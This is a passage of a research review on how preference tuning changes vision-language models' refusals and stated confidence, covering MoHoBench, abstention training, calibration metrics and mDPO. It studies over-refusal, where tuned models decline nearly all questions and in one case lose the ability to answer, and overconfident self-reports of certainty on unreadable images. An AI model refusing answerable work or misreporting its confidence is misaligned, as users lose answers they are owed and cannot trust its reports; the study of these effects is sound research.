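Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, label each response as an attempted answer or as a refusal that cites missing evidence, cites safety or gives no clear reason. They count hedged answers as attempts and separately flag responses that contain both a refusal and a real attempt to answer. Zhu and colleagues count implicit refusals as well as explicit ones. In an implicit refusal, a model calls the question complex and gives no definite answer, so the two studies may classify the same vague reply differently.

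Neither scheme counts hedging words, so the refusal rates don't measure whether tuning makes a model write "possibly" or "appears to" more often. A direct test would count such words in the same model's answers before and after tuning, and check whether the qualified claims are wrong more often than the plain ones. Refusal rates also don't measure how often a model leaves things out without saying so, as in the tuned models that Lee studied, whose captions stay long but name fewer objects.

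Even refusals for lack of evidence may have several causes inside a model. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) adjusted internal features of LLaVA-1.6 to make it abstain more. The adjustment worked best when the image or the answer options did not fit the question, and less well when the options were sensible but the right one was missing.

### How often models decline unprompted

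MoHoBench has 12,158 questions about 2,334 images. Some questions need context from outside the picture, some assume something false about it, some are subjective or philosophical, and some refer vaguely to "the thing". Across 28 models, the average refusal rate was 21.3 percent. Zhu and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of five strong models had tried to answer, which lowers that figure.

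Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, made answerable questions unanswerable, for example by masking the relevant part of the picture or rewriting the question to require information that was not there. One of their sets has 553 science and engineering questions from MMMU, about half of them unanswerable. With an ordinary prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 1.2 percent of the unanswerable questions, Qwen2.5-32B-VL 4.0 percent and GPT-5 4.9 percent. Asking for step-by-step reasoning first made little difference. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

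A prompt that spelled out consequences for wrong answers had a much larger effect. With it, Claude declined 41.7 percent of the unanswerable questions, and its accuracy on the answerable ones fell only from 60.7 to 59.7 percent. GPT-5 declined 37.2 percent but lost 6.5 points of accuracy. Claude, at least, could already distinguish many of the unanswerable questions from the answerable ones, but answered them anyway without this prompt.

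In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for why text models guess rather than decline. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so declining is never the best choice, because any guess has some chance of earning a point. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers who optimise for such scores therefore reward guessing.

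Their remedy is to state a confidence target $t$ in the instructions and subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If a model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when $p > t$. With a target of 50 percent a mistake costs one point, and with a target of 90 percent it costs nine.

Ordinary accuracy tests reward a guess at any level of confidence, but preference data meant to reduce hallucination can reward leaving out any claim the model is not certain of. RLAIF-V's scoring rule counts only false claims, so a claim with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $-(1-p)$. Leaving the claim out scores zero, which is better unless the model is certain. Neither this rule nor an ordinary accuracy test teaches a model to make a claim when the evidence is good enough and leave it out when it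 is not.

### Refusal rates after four kinds of training

Suresh and colleagues tuned three open models on 10,000 examples and tested them on 900 held-out MoHoBench questions about 176 images. They compared supervised tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the desired answers, with DPO, SimPO and ORPO. ORPO combines supervised training on the preferred answers with a term that compares them to the rejected ones. Each model answered once without added instructions and once with an instruction before the question to refuse if the image lacked the evidence. The table gives the refusal rates in percent, first without that instruction and then with it.

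| Training | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 / 40.9 | 26.6 / 65.4 | 34.7 / 65.0 |
| Supervised | 87.7 / 99.7 | 90.3 / 98.3 | 94.9 / 99.9 |
| ORPO | 83.9 / 99.1 | 87.3 / 96.7 | 94.2 / 99.6 |
| DPO | 40.4 / 75.1 | 31.1 / 70.4 | 88.7 / 92.8 |
| SimPO | 20.0 / 48.2 | 27.7 / 68.2 | 38.9 / 69.8 |

ORPO's results are close to those of supervised tuning, probably because it also trains the model to reproduce refusals. DPO and SimPO, which only compare answers, had much smaller effects, except for DPO on Qwen. The instruction alone, with no training, raised InternVL3-2B's refusal rate about as much as DPO did, and raised InternVL3-8B's far more than DPO did.

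Many of the new refusals include an attempted answer. Without the instruction, at most 2.4 percent of the untuned models' responses mixed a refusal with an attempted answer. The share was between 17 and 28 percent after supervised tuning and between 13 and 33 percent after ORPO. DPO left it at about 2 percent or less in the InternVL models but raised it to 24.1 percent in Qwen. The line between refusing and answering can be unclear. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, Qwen wrote after DPO that the costumed dogs were not at a real event and might be in a studio picture, which the image does not establish either.

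Mixed responses do not account for the whole increase. Qwen refused 798 of the 900 questions after DPO, and 217 of its responses were mixed. Even if all 217 were among the refusals, 581 unmixed refusals would remain, or 65 percent of the questions, nearly twice the total number of refusals before tuning.

Suresh and colleagues also checked whether the tuned models had started to refuse everything. None of them refused any of 176 requests to explain what was in an image. On 650 MMMU questions, accuracy changed by between −2.15 and +0.92 points, and every interval included zero. These results rule out blanket refusal, but neither check closely resembles the MoHoBench questions, because the requests for explanations don't ask about a specific detail and MMMU is mostly multiple choice. A model could pass both checks and still refuse an answerable question about why a man is holding an umbrella.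 Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that they had no matched answerable questions.

### More refusals from the same evidence

Every question in MoHoBench is unanswerable, so a model that refused all of them without looking at the images would score 100 percent. The share of Qwen's refusals that cited missing evidence rose from 71 percent before DPO to 97 percent after. This doesn't show that the model checked the images, because it could have learned the explanation along with the refusal from its training answers. Zhu and colleagues' preferred answers contain both, because the prompt used to write them required an explanation of why the question was unanswerable.

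The subjective questions are a reason to suspect that wording triggers many of the refusals. One asks whether a lone giraffe in a landscape prompts reflection on humanity's search for belonging. The question alone shows that no photograph can settle it. Untuned Qwen refused only 6.2 percent of the 305 subjective questions. After DPO it attempted just 102 of all 900 questions, so it must have refused at least 203 of the subjective ones. It could have learned to refuse them from their wording, without examining the images more closely.

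In other experiments, Suresh and colleagues changed refusal rates without changing the image or the question. In one, they told the models to refuse if the request "should not be answered", without mentioning evidence or the image. This raised refusals by 22 to 41 points, and in InternVL3-2B it had a larger effect than the instruction about evidence. An instruction to refuse only harmful requests had a smaller and less consistent effect, ranging from a drop of 1.6 points to a rise of 13.2.

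Refusals also depended on where the instruction appeared. Moving the sentence about evidence from before the question to after it lowered refusals by about 8 points in both InternVL models but raised them by 15 points in Qwen. Depending on the model, 14 to 24 percent of questions switched between an answer and a refusal. The evidence in the images was unchanged, so these switches came from how the models handled the prompt.

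In a third experiment, they averaged each model's internal state over questions it had refused and over questions it had answered, then added the difference between the averages to its internal state as it processed new questions. Refusals rose in all 21 combinations of model and prompt, by 1.1 to 15.1 points. A random change of the same size, tested in two prompt conditions, did not reliably raise refusals. The added difference was fixed in advance, so it could not have supplied information about a new image. It made the models more likely to refuse, much as a general drop in readiness to commit to an answer would.

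Zhu and colleagues found that refusal rates generally fell when they added noise to 250 pictures and asked five models 1,000 questions about them. A model that refused for lack of evidence should have refused at least as often with the noisy pictures. Part of the drop may have occurred because noise can hide the details that contradict a question's false premise. Reducing the contrast had mixed effects.

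### The same methods with a different recipe

Zhu and colleagues tuned models on 5,000 pairs with a refusal as the preferred answer, mixed with 5,000 pairs from RLHF-V to prevent excessive refusal. On 1,320 test questions, DPO raised InternVL2.5-8B's refusal rate from 13.1 to 96.9 percent and InternVL2.5-2B's from 14.3 to 89.5 percent. These increases are much larger than those Suresh and colleagues found in the newer InternVL3 models. The contrast is sharper for SimPO, which both teams applied to Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The refusal rate rose from 28.9 to 99.6 percent in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, but only from 34.7 to 38.9 percent in Suresh and colleagues'. The starting rates are similar, so different standards for counting refusals are unlikely to explain the gap. A method's effect evidently depends heavily on the training data and settings.

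Zhu and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the reasons given for refusing on a scale from 1 to 10, with 1 to 3 meaning that the response gave no reason. The untuned models averaged between 5.1 and 7.0. Supervised tuning and ORPO lowered the averages to between 3.1 and 4.3, while DPO kept them within 0.8 points of the untuned averages. By this measure, DPO taught better refusals than the other two methods. However, the averages cover different sets of questions. Untuned models refuse only a minority of the questions, presumably those where the problem is easiest to see, while tuned models have to justify refusing nearly all of them.

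In one case the tuned model seems to have lost the ability to answer. Zhu and colleagues repeated the training with only COCO images and tested on images from another collection. DPO then raised Qwen's refusal rate from 29.7 to 99.9 percent, but the model's MMMU accuracy fell from 50.9 to 17.0 percent, which is below chance. Either refusing most of the questions or failing to answer in the required form would produce such a score. With the full training set, DPO had left the same model's MMMU accuracy at 50.6 percent. Each tuned model with a high refusal rate should therefore be tested on answerable questions, even if an earlier run of the same method passed.

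### How training examples set the default answer

Why would a model refuse when it doesn't know, if training only showed it examples of refusals? Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied this with Llama 2 7B, a text model. Their hypothesis concerns training questions that go beyond what the model already knows. It cannot learn a general way to answer them, but it can still lower its training loss by learning which kind of answer they tend to have. The best such answer ignores the question:

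$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the target answer or the reward for example $i$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss, and $P$ is a single distribution over answers for all unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues predicted that the model would fall back on $P_{\text{unf}}$ when later given an unfamiliar question.

They tested this on trivia questions, measuring unfamiliarity by how many of 12 answers sampled from the model before training were wrong. One model, trained on the true answers, gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. A second was trained to answer "I don't know" only to unfamiliar questions, and it did so more often as familiarity fell. A third had the same number of "I don't know" targets, assigned to questions at random, and it declined familiar and unfamiliar questions about equally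 often. Only the second model, whose training refusals matched the gaps in its knowledge, learned to decline selectively.

Rewards had a similar effect. In one reinforcement learning run, a right answer scored 2 points, while a wrong answer and an abstention each scored −3. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions. In a second run, abstaining scored 0 instead, and the model learned to abstain on those questions. Under the second run's rewards, an answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected reward of $2p - 3(1-p) = 5p - 3$, so answering beats abstaining on average only when $p$ is above 60 percent.

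If this carries over to images, developers should attach refusals to whatever the particular model cannot make out. The MoHoBench training data instead sort questions by type. The preferred answer to a question about the dogs' event is a refusal for every model, but a question about a visible detail gets no refusal even when the detail is too small for a given model to make out. Such data may teach the model which kinds of question to decline without teaching it to decline when it cannot make out enough of the image to answer. That would fit the results on subjective questions, although nobody has run Kang and colleagues' experiment on a preference-tuned vision-language model with this control.

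### The cost in correct answers

Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, counted what a model loses when it learns to abstain. The study used supervised training rather than preference tuning, but the same method of counting would work for both. Zhang first trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to answer multiple-choice questions about images, then added abstention in several ways. Every question had a "none of the above" option, which was correct in the unanswerable versions because the right answer was missing, the other options did not fit the question, or the picture came from a different question.

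The test had 5,626 answerable and 5,052 unanswerable items. "Lost" counts answerable items that the model got right before learning to abstain and wrong afterwards, and "corrected" counts the reverse.

| Method | Accuracy, answerable | Correct abstention | Lost | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before abstention training | 87.2% | 54.6% | | |
| Supervised abstention training | 85.3% | 87.5% | 140 | 33 |
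| EmbLoRA | 86.9% | 64.7% | 62 | 41 |
| ReFrain, strict threshold | 87.2% | 61.9% | 0 | 0 |
| ReFrain, looser threshold | 87.1% | 74.1% | 8 | 0 |
| Same probe, default threshold | 81.9% | 92.2% | 298 | 0 |

The net change in accuracy understates how many correct answers a model loses. With EmbLoRA, which trains the model with an added signal of how well image and text match, accuracy fell by less than half a point, but 62 right answers became wrong. Ordinary abstention training did more damage, especially to recently acquired skills. Of 57 answers that the model had gained in the preceding round of training, it lost 34. Still, gaining about 1,660 correct abstentions while losing 140 answers is worthwhile wherever a wrong answer is much worse than none.

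The number of right answers lost also varies with the test. On a fresh set of 912 answerable items about diagrams, the same abstention-trained model lost only 4 right answers and corrected 5 wrong ones. It abstained correctly on about 71 percent of the unanswerable items, compared with 66 percent for ReFrain's looser setting, which lost no right answers.

Zhang's own method, ReFrain, does not change the answering model. A linear classifier, or probe, uses the scores the model gives to every possible first token of its answer to estimate whether the question is answerable. If the estimate falls below a threshold, ReFrain replaces the answer with "none of the above". Zhang sets the threshold on separate images, allowing the loss of either no right answers or at most 0.5 percent of them.

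The probe works without changing the model's weights, so the model's output scores already distinguished many unanswerable questions from answerable ones. Training a model to abstain could therefore work largely by teaching it to use information it already has. Some of that information may not be visual, because two of the three kinds of unanswerable question change only the answer options, not the image.

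### When declining is the right answer

Better grounding would not let a model name the dogs' event from that picture. When the image lacks the evidence, declining is the correct answer, and a model that relied fully on the image would decline. An open refusal is also more useful than a silent omission, because someone who cannot see the picture learns that the event is unknown and can ask somebody else. Training can also make refusals selective. Zhang reports a score that gives credit only when a model answers the answerable version of a question and declines the unanswerable one, in every order of the options. Supervised abstention training raised this score from 38.9 to 66.4 percent, which refusing every question could not have done.

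A higher refusal rate does not by itself show better grounding. A single sentence in the prompt or a fixed change to the model's internal state can raise the rate without the model extracting any more information from the image. Refusals also reduce the number of false statements because the model makes fewer claims, as it does in shorter captions. They are evidence of grounding only if they depend on the image when the question's wording gives no clue that it is unanswerable.

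Zhang's items with a swapped picture come close to such a test, because the question and options stay the same and whether an answer exists depends only on the image. A test of Suresh and colleagues' DPO models on these items should include the untuned models, instructed to refuse when evidence is missing. If tuning had improved the use of evidence, the tuned models would decline more questions with mismatched pictures than the instructed models, and correctly answer at least as many with matching pictures.

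## Does a tuned model's confidence show that it knows what it can see?

There is little evidence that a tuned model's confidence reflects what it can see. Several vision-language models report about 90 percent confidence in their answers about pictures too dark or foggy for them to read, and preference training on text models tends to keep stated confidence high. Training aimed at confidence can correct the numbers, but they may still not depend on what the image shows. Most of the evidence is indirect because no published study appears to report a vision-language model's confidence before and after preference tuning aimed only at hallucination.

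### Calibration and discrimination

Researchers measure a model's confidence in two ways. Stated confidence is a number the model writes when asked how sure it is. Internal confidence comes from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer. Stated and internal confidence can differ for the same answer.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, usually ten, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right:

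$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, $|B_m|$ is the number in bin $m$, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of those that are right, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence.

Discrimination is a model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the confidence carries no information about which answers are right.

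Suppose a model gives 100 answers and 60 are right. The table shows four ways it might state its confidence in them.

| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Error rate on the 60 most confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% every time | 0.30 | 0.50 | 40% |
| 60% every time | 0 | 0.50 | 40% |
| 95% on 60 answers (57 right), 7.5% on 40 (3 right) | 0 | 0.94 | 5% |
| 99% on the same 60, 80% on the same 40 | 0.31 | 0.94 | 5% |

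A model that always reports 60 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it is hedging uniformly, and its confidence doesn't help a user pick out the 40 wrong answers. The model in the third row is equally well calibrated and could decline 40 questions while losing only three right answers. The confidence scores in the fourth row are far too high, but they rank the answers as well as those in the third, and a developer could correct them without retraining the model.

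The last column gives one point on the risk-coverage curve, which plots a model's error rate against its coverage as it declines the questions it is least confident about. Coverage here means the share of questions the model answers, not the objects it names. The curve is flat at 40 percent for the two uniform models. For the other two, it stays at 5 percent until the model answers more than 60 questions, then rises to 40 percent.

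If a model becomes less ready to commit in general, all its confidence scores fall but their order stays the same. This improves ECE in an overconfident model without changing AUROC, much as a stricter criterion on yes/no questions can raise accuracy without raising sensitivity. An overconfident model's ECE also improves when its accuracy rises and its confidence stays the same. For example, if a model always reports 90 percent confidence and its accuracy rises from 60 to 70 percent, its ECE falls from 0.30 to 0.20.

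### Preference training in text models

Preference training could teach caution if the pairs rewarded it, but ordinary pairs seem to favour confident answers. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached random confidence scores to answers from a standard test of reward models. They compared two copies of the same answer, one with a score of 7 to 10 and the other with 0 to 3. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher score, even when people had rejected the answer. A model trained with DPO showed the same bias when its probabilities were used to compute rewards.

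Leng and colleagues also compared models' stated confidence on multiple-choice questions before and after preference training. The scores covered a range of values before training, but were mostly near the top of the scale after DPO or reinforcement learning from a reward model.

The effect on calibration error (ECE) is less clear. Leng and colleagues tested a Mistral-7B model and its DPO version on six sets of questions, with and without step-by-step reasoning. ECE rose in six comparisons and fell in the other six. In eleven of the twelve, it moved in the opposite direction to accuracy, as it would if stated confidence had hardly changed. AUROC stayed between 0.50 and 0.63 and changed by at most about 0.04, so DPO did little to improve how well the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, even where ECE fell.

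Different preference pairs can improve calibration. Leng and colleagues added comparisons that favor high confidence in preferred answers and low confidence in rejected ones. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, ECE fell from 0.29 after ordinary DPO to 0.10, and AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.62. Ordinary DPO on the same answers lowered ECE to 0.21, so some of the improvement came from the extra training data.

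Broader comparisons point the same way, though they can't isolate preference training. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense compared six text models with the versions their developers had trained to follow instructions. The later versions' probabilities for multiple-choice answers had an ECE about 13 points higher on average, and using the chat format added almost 3 more. Models were also more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's, by 16 to 27 points depending on how the researchers asked, a difference that can't come from evidence about the question.

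Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers can raise confidence too. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, and its average internal confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Because expected calibration error (ECE) can fall simply because accuracy improves, they also computed a version that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. This version rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

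Such a reward gives the model no reason to keep any probability on alternatives when it is unsure. They go too far, though, in arguing that the best policy puts all its probability on one correct answer, since spreading the probability over several correct answers earns the same reward.

A reward for accurate confidence changes the incentive. The Brier score penalises the squared difference between stated confidence $c$ and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

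$$-p\,(1-c)^2 - (1-p)\,c^2$$

which is highest at $c = p$. With $p = 0.6$, stating 60 percent costs 0.24 on average and stating 90 percent costs 0.33. In experiments on small text models, *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that rewards based on the Brier score produced well-calibrated models, while rewards that penalised overconfidence less left them overconfident.

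### How a model can say less and still be overconfident

All of this is consistent with the finding that several tuned vision-language models name fewer objects, because a model can become more reluctant to mention doubtful objects and more confident about the rest.

Suppose a base model names ten objects. It gives six a probability of 90 percent, and five of those are real. It gives the other four 50 percent, and two are real. The tuned model leaves out those four and gives the remaining six 98 percent. The share of false objects drops from three in ten to one in six, but ECE rises from 0.04 to 0.15.

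AUROC also falls, from 0.69 to 0.50, although the model used its confidence to choose which objects to omit. The omitted objects are no longer scored, and the remaining ones all have the same confidence. Comparing each model's own captions can therefore make useful selectivity look like a loss of discrimination. To measure how tuning changed a model's confidence, researchers should score the same claims before and after.

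Preference pairs for hallucination give a model an incentive to drop doubtful claims but no clear incentive to express doubt about the rest. RLAIF-V's scoring rule, for example, has no term for how firmly the model states a claim. Unless some pairs compare "a fork" with "possibly a fork", the training data don't directly teach the model when to qualify a claim.

Readers of a caption usually don't see the model's confidence scores, and a plain sentence sounds certain. A reader who believed every word would be misled much less often by RLAIF-V than by its base model, but still couldn't tell which objects to doubt.

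### Stated confidence in vision-language models

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, asked models of several types for their confidence and found that most were overconfident. These are some of the results on MMMU-Pro, a harder set of college-level questions, and MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams:

| Model | How it reasons | MMMU-Pro: accuracy, ECE | MathVision: accuracy, ECE |
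|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | With images | 73.7%, 0.047 | 56.0%, 0.111 |
| o4-mini | With images | 68.7%, 0.174 | 52.4%, 0.327 |
| o1 | In text | 70.4%, 0.245 | 51.0%, 0.447 |
| GPT-4.1 | Instruction-tuned | 65.0%, 0.321 | 43.0%, 0.535 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Instruction-tuned | 38.7%, 0.496 | 24.9%, 0.660 |

Qwen got a quarter of the MathVision problems right. If its confidence exceeded its accuracy in every bin, its confidence averaged about 91 percent. Accuracy explains only some of the differences in expected calibration error (ECE) between models. On MMMU-Pro, o1 was nearly as accurate as o3, yet its ECE was five times as high.

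Xuan and colleagues attribute the better results of o3 and o4-mini to reasoning with the image as well as the text. That may be right, but both models come from OpenAI and could differ from the others in many ways. The instruction-tuned models had typically gone through both supervised and preference training, so the comparison can't isolate what preference training contributed.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) come closest to a before-and-after test on hallucination data in *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation*. They took examples from Yu and colleagues' AI-feedback data, located the object that each question was about and added noise to that part of the picture. The more noise they added, the lower the confidence they trained the model to state. They used supervised training first, then SimPO, with the correct confidence $c$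 as the preferred answer and $100 - c$ as the rejected one.

On POPE's adversarial questions, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.185 to 0.129 for InternVL2-8B and from 0.477 to 0.395 for Qwen2-VL-7B. Qwen's result is hard to interpret because, before training, the model gave the correct answer the highest confidence only 4 percent of the time. Guessing between yes and no would give about 50 percent, so Qwen may have failed at the format of the task, perhaps by giving both answers the same number. InternVL2 rose from 66 to 78 percent on the same measure, which is a more believable gain.

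The control experiments matter more for judging preference tuning. On the same adversarial questions, SimPO without the supervised stage brought almost no gain for Qwen2-VL. Using both stages on the original data, without the added noise, brought no improvement, and neither did adding noise to the whole picture. So in this one model, hallucination data and a preference loss were not enough to correct stated confidence. The gain depended on examples that tied confidence to how visible a particular object was.

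The training label is weak, however, because it depends on the amount of noise in the picture and not on whether the answer is right. The label for an undamaged picture is always full confidence, even if the model can't make out the object in it.

### Good calibration without checking the description

The largest improvements come from reinforcement learning that targets confidence. In *VL-Calibration*, Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026) had models describe what they saw, reason about it, and state a separate confidence for each step. They rewarded correct answers and applied Brier penalties. To judge the visual step without labels, they hid 80 percent of the image and measured how much the model's probabilities for its own description changed. They counted a description as visually certain if it depended strongly on the image and the model's uncertainty about its wording was low.

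Across 13 benchmarks, the method lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's ECE from 0.421 to 0.098 and raised its AUROC from 0.52 to 0.76. Accuracy also rose by 21 points, which could by itself account for about two thirds of the drop in ECE. The accuracy gain does not explain the higher AUROC in the same way. After training, the model's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined what this improved confidence depends on. They let the model write its description, reasoning and answer, then hid this text while it gave its confidence. If the model's confidence came from judging its own work, hiding that work should have lowered it. Hiding the text lowered the untrained 4B model's average confidence by 4.3 points but raised the calibrated model's by 1.2 points.

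Another test changed one detail at a time to introduce an error, such as a wrong colour or count in the description. Averaged over errors in the description, the reasoning and the answer, models gave the correct version 5.9 points more confidence than the flawed one before calibration training and 5.3 points more afterwards. Models responded least to errors in the visual description. They also did not consistently lower their confidence after writing things like "wait" or "let me recheck".

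Yang and colleagues suggest that a model can reach a low ECE by learning how often it is right on questions of a given difficulty. Recognising hard questions would also raise AUROC, and a model might recognise them partly from their wording.

These results are good evidence that the model doesn't check its written description, but they don't show that its confidence is independent of the image. The model could still see the image when its own text was hidden, so it may have based its confidence on the image and the question. When the researchers falsified a visual detail in that text, they left the final answer correct, so high confidence in the answer was not necessarily a mistake. Testing whether the model's confidence depends on the image requires changing the image.

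### Confidence when the image is damaged or missing

A model's stated confidence often barely changes when the image is degraded. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) tested Qwen2-VL-2B under 19 image conditions. Average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all of them, including a low-light condition in which only 22 percent of the answers were right. Internal confidence, measured from the model's probabilities, was much better at detecting the errors, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.99.

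Rewording the request for confidence may not help. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) tested models on foggy scenes with a visibility of about two metres. Qwen3-VL-2B answered 22 percent of the questions correctly but stated an average confidence of 0.90. When the prompt told it to give a low number if the image was too unclear, its average confidence rose to 0.96. The internal confidence of the three confident models also stayed high in this study, so the better internal signal in Qwen2-VL-2B does not carry over to every model and kind of image damage.

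Larger sets of models show the same tendency. *Know What You do not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) found that three vision-language models estimated their own uncertainty less accurately as image corruption became more severe. *MedQ-Deg* (2026) found that on medical images, the gap between confidence and accuracy widened in every model tested as image quality worsened.

A model's confidence can even rise when the image is blank or missing. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026), MedGemma's confidence in its chosen answer was 57 out of 100 with the real mammogram and 95 with a blank image or none. Its confidence in the correct answer fell to 10 or less. InternVL's confidence in its choice rose from 18.5 to 57.6. A language prior could produce this pattern, because removing the real image also removes any visual evidence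 against the expected answer.

Another experiment suggests that the mere presence of an image affects confidence. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) replaced photographs with detailed written descriptions. Accuracy on visual questions fell from 88.3 to 72.3 percent, and the model became severely overconfident. Generating a new image from the description partly restored accuracy and calibration, even though that image could hardly have contained more reliable information about the original photograph than the text did.

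There is also evidence that internal confidence can respond to the image as it should. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) used 149 POPE questions whose correct answer was yes. With the image removed, the average probability of "yes" fell close to the point where the model would switch to "no". Masking the object or swapping it for another also reduced the probability substantially. Because this differs from the mammography result, findings from one task or one way of measuring confidence may not generalise to others.

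All these studies tested finished models. In *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured internal confidence before and after training, though they used reinforcement learning rather than preference pairs. They rewarded Qwen2.5-VL-7B for being less confident when the important part of an image was noisy, and for matching its confidence to whether its answer was right.

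On MathVision, tuning made the model's confidence much more sensitive to the image but only slightly more useful for finding errors. The drop in confidence caused by noise grew from 0.32 to 1.39, on a scale that reflects how sharply the model concentrates its probabilities. The drop also grew when part of the image was hidden or the viewpoint changed, so the model had learned to do more than recognise noise. But on undamaged images, ECE fell only from 0.646 to 0.622, and AUROC rose only from 0.55 to 0.59.

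### Separating hedging, prior suppression and better use of the image

A lower ECE after tuning is compatible with all three explanations. A higher AUROC on the same set of claims rules out purely uniform hedging, which would leave the ranking of claims by confidence unchanged. If AUROC does not change, the tuned model may be hedging uniformly, or it may have changed its answers but kept its old confidence in them.

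A model can be confidently wrong because it misread an image it relied on, or because it answered from expectation and barely used the image. The difference matters for grounding, but high confidence doesn't distinguish the two. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) looks for the second kind of error among the fifth of answers that depend least on the image, because a confidence threshold alone would miss these errors.

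Lee's study found that the base model's confidence lost most of its ability to rank real objects above false ones when the model was given the wrong photograph. Assessing the effect of preference tuning also requires measuring tuned models on the same objects, but there are no such figures for RLAIF-V or the others.

The wrong photograph is essential to that comparison because prior suppression can improve both ECE and AUROC. Suppose a base model affirms 100 objects with 90 percent confidence each. Forty are typical of their scenes, such as forks beside plates, but only 20 of these are present. The other 60 are unusual, and 54 of them are present. ECE is 0.16 and AUROC is 0.50. Tuning then lowers the model's confidence in every typical object to 50 percent, regardless of the image. ECE falls to zero and AUROC rises to 0.75, although the model has learned nothing about using the image. If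 researchers score the same objects with the wrong photographs, AUROC remains 0.75, whereas an advantage that came from the image would mostly disappear.

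## Do training methods that compare images teach better use of evidence?

Training methods that compare images may teach models to use visual evidence better, but the support for this is weaker than the drop in hallucination suggests. These methods usually lower hallucination more than ordinary DPO does, though coverage often falls too, or the paper does not report it. A model can also reduce the added losses partly by learning to recognise damaged images. The clearest demonstration that training can teach a model to use the image comes from reinforcement learning on specially built tasks.

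### One answer, two images

Ordinary DPO compares two answers to the same image, so a model can lower its loss through wording alone. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues developed mDPO, which also compares one answer under two images. Write $\rho(y, m)$ for the same probability ratio as in the DPO loss, with the image $m$ shown explicitly. Each training pair then contributes three losses, which mDPO adds with equal weight:

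1. The ordinary DPO loss, which compares the preferred answer $y_w$ with the rejected answer $y_l$ under the original image.
2. An image loss, which compares the preferred answer under the original image $m$ and under a damaged copy $m'$: $-\log \sigma\big(\beta[\log \rho(y_w, m) - \log \rho(y_w, m')]\big)$.
3. An anchor loss, which rises if the preferred answer becomes less probable than it was before training: $-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w, m) - \delta\big)$, with $\delta = 0$ by default.

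The damaged copy is a random crop of less than 20 percent of the original image. The text-only part of the answer's log-probability cancels in the image loss, so making the preferred wording more probable regardless of the image does not lower that loss.

The anchor discourages a fall in the preferred answer's probability but does not prevent it. Suppose again that the preferred answer becomes half as probable and the rejected one a hundredth as probable. With $\beta = 0.1$, the anchor loss rises from 0.69 to 0.73, but the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.52, so their sum still falls.

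### Results with coverage

Wang and colleagues trained two models on 10,000 preference pairs. These are their AMBER results, in percent:

| Model | Training | CHAIR | Coverage | Descriptions with a false object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B | None | 9.8 | 75.6 | 64.9 |
| | DPO | 7.9 | 74.1 | 58.9 |
| | mDPO | 4.9 | 67.4 | 37.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 7.4 | 51.8 | 34.7 |
| | DPO | 6.5 | 55.1 | 34.5 |
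| | mDPO | 4.4 | 52.4 | 24.5 |

On Bunny, mDPO removed more real objects than false ones from the model's descriptions, although Wang and colleagues call the loss of coverage minor. By a rough count from CHAIR and coverage, the untuned model named about 76 real objects and 8 false ones for every 100 annotated objects in the pictures. After mDPO, it named about 67 real objects and 3.5 false ones.

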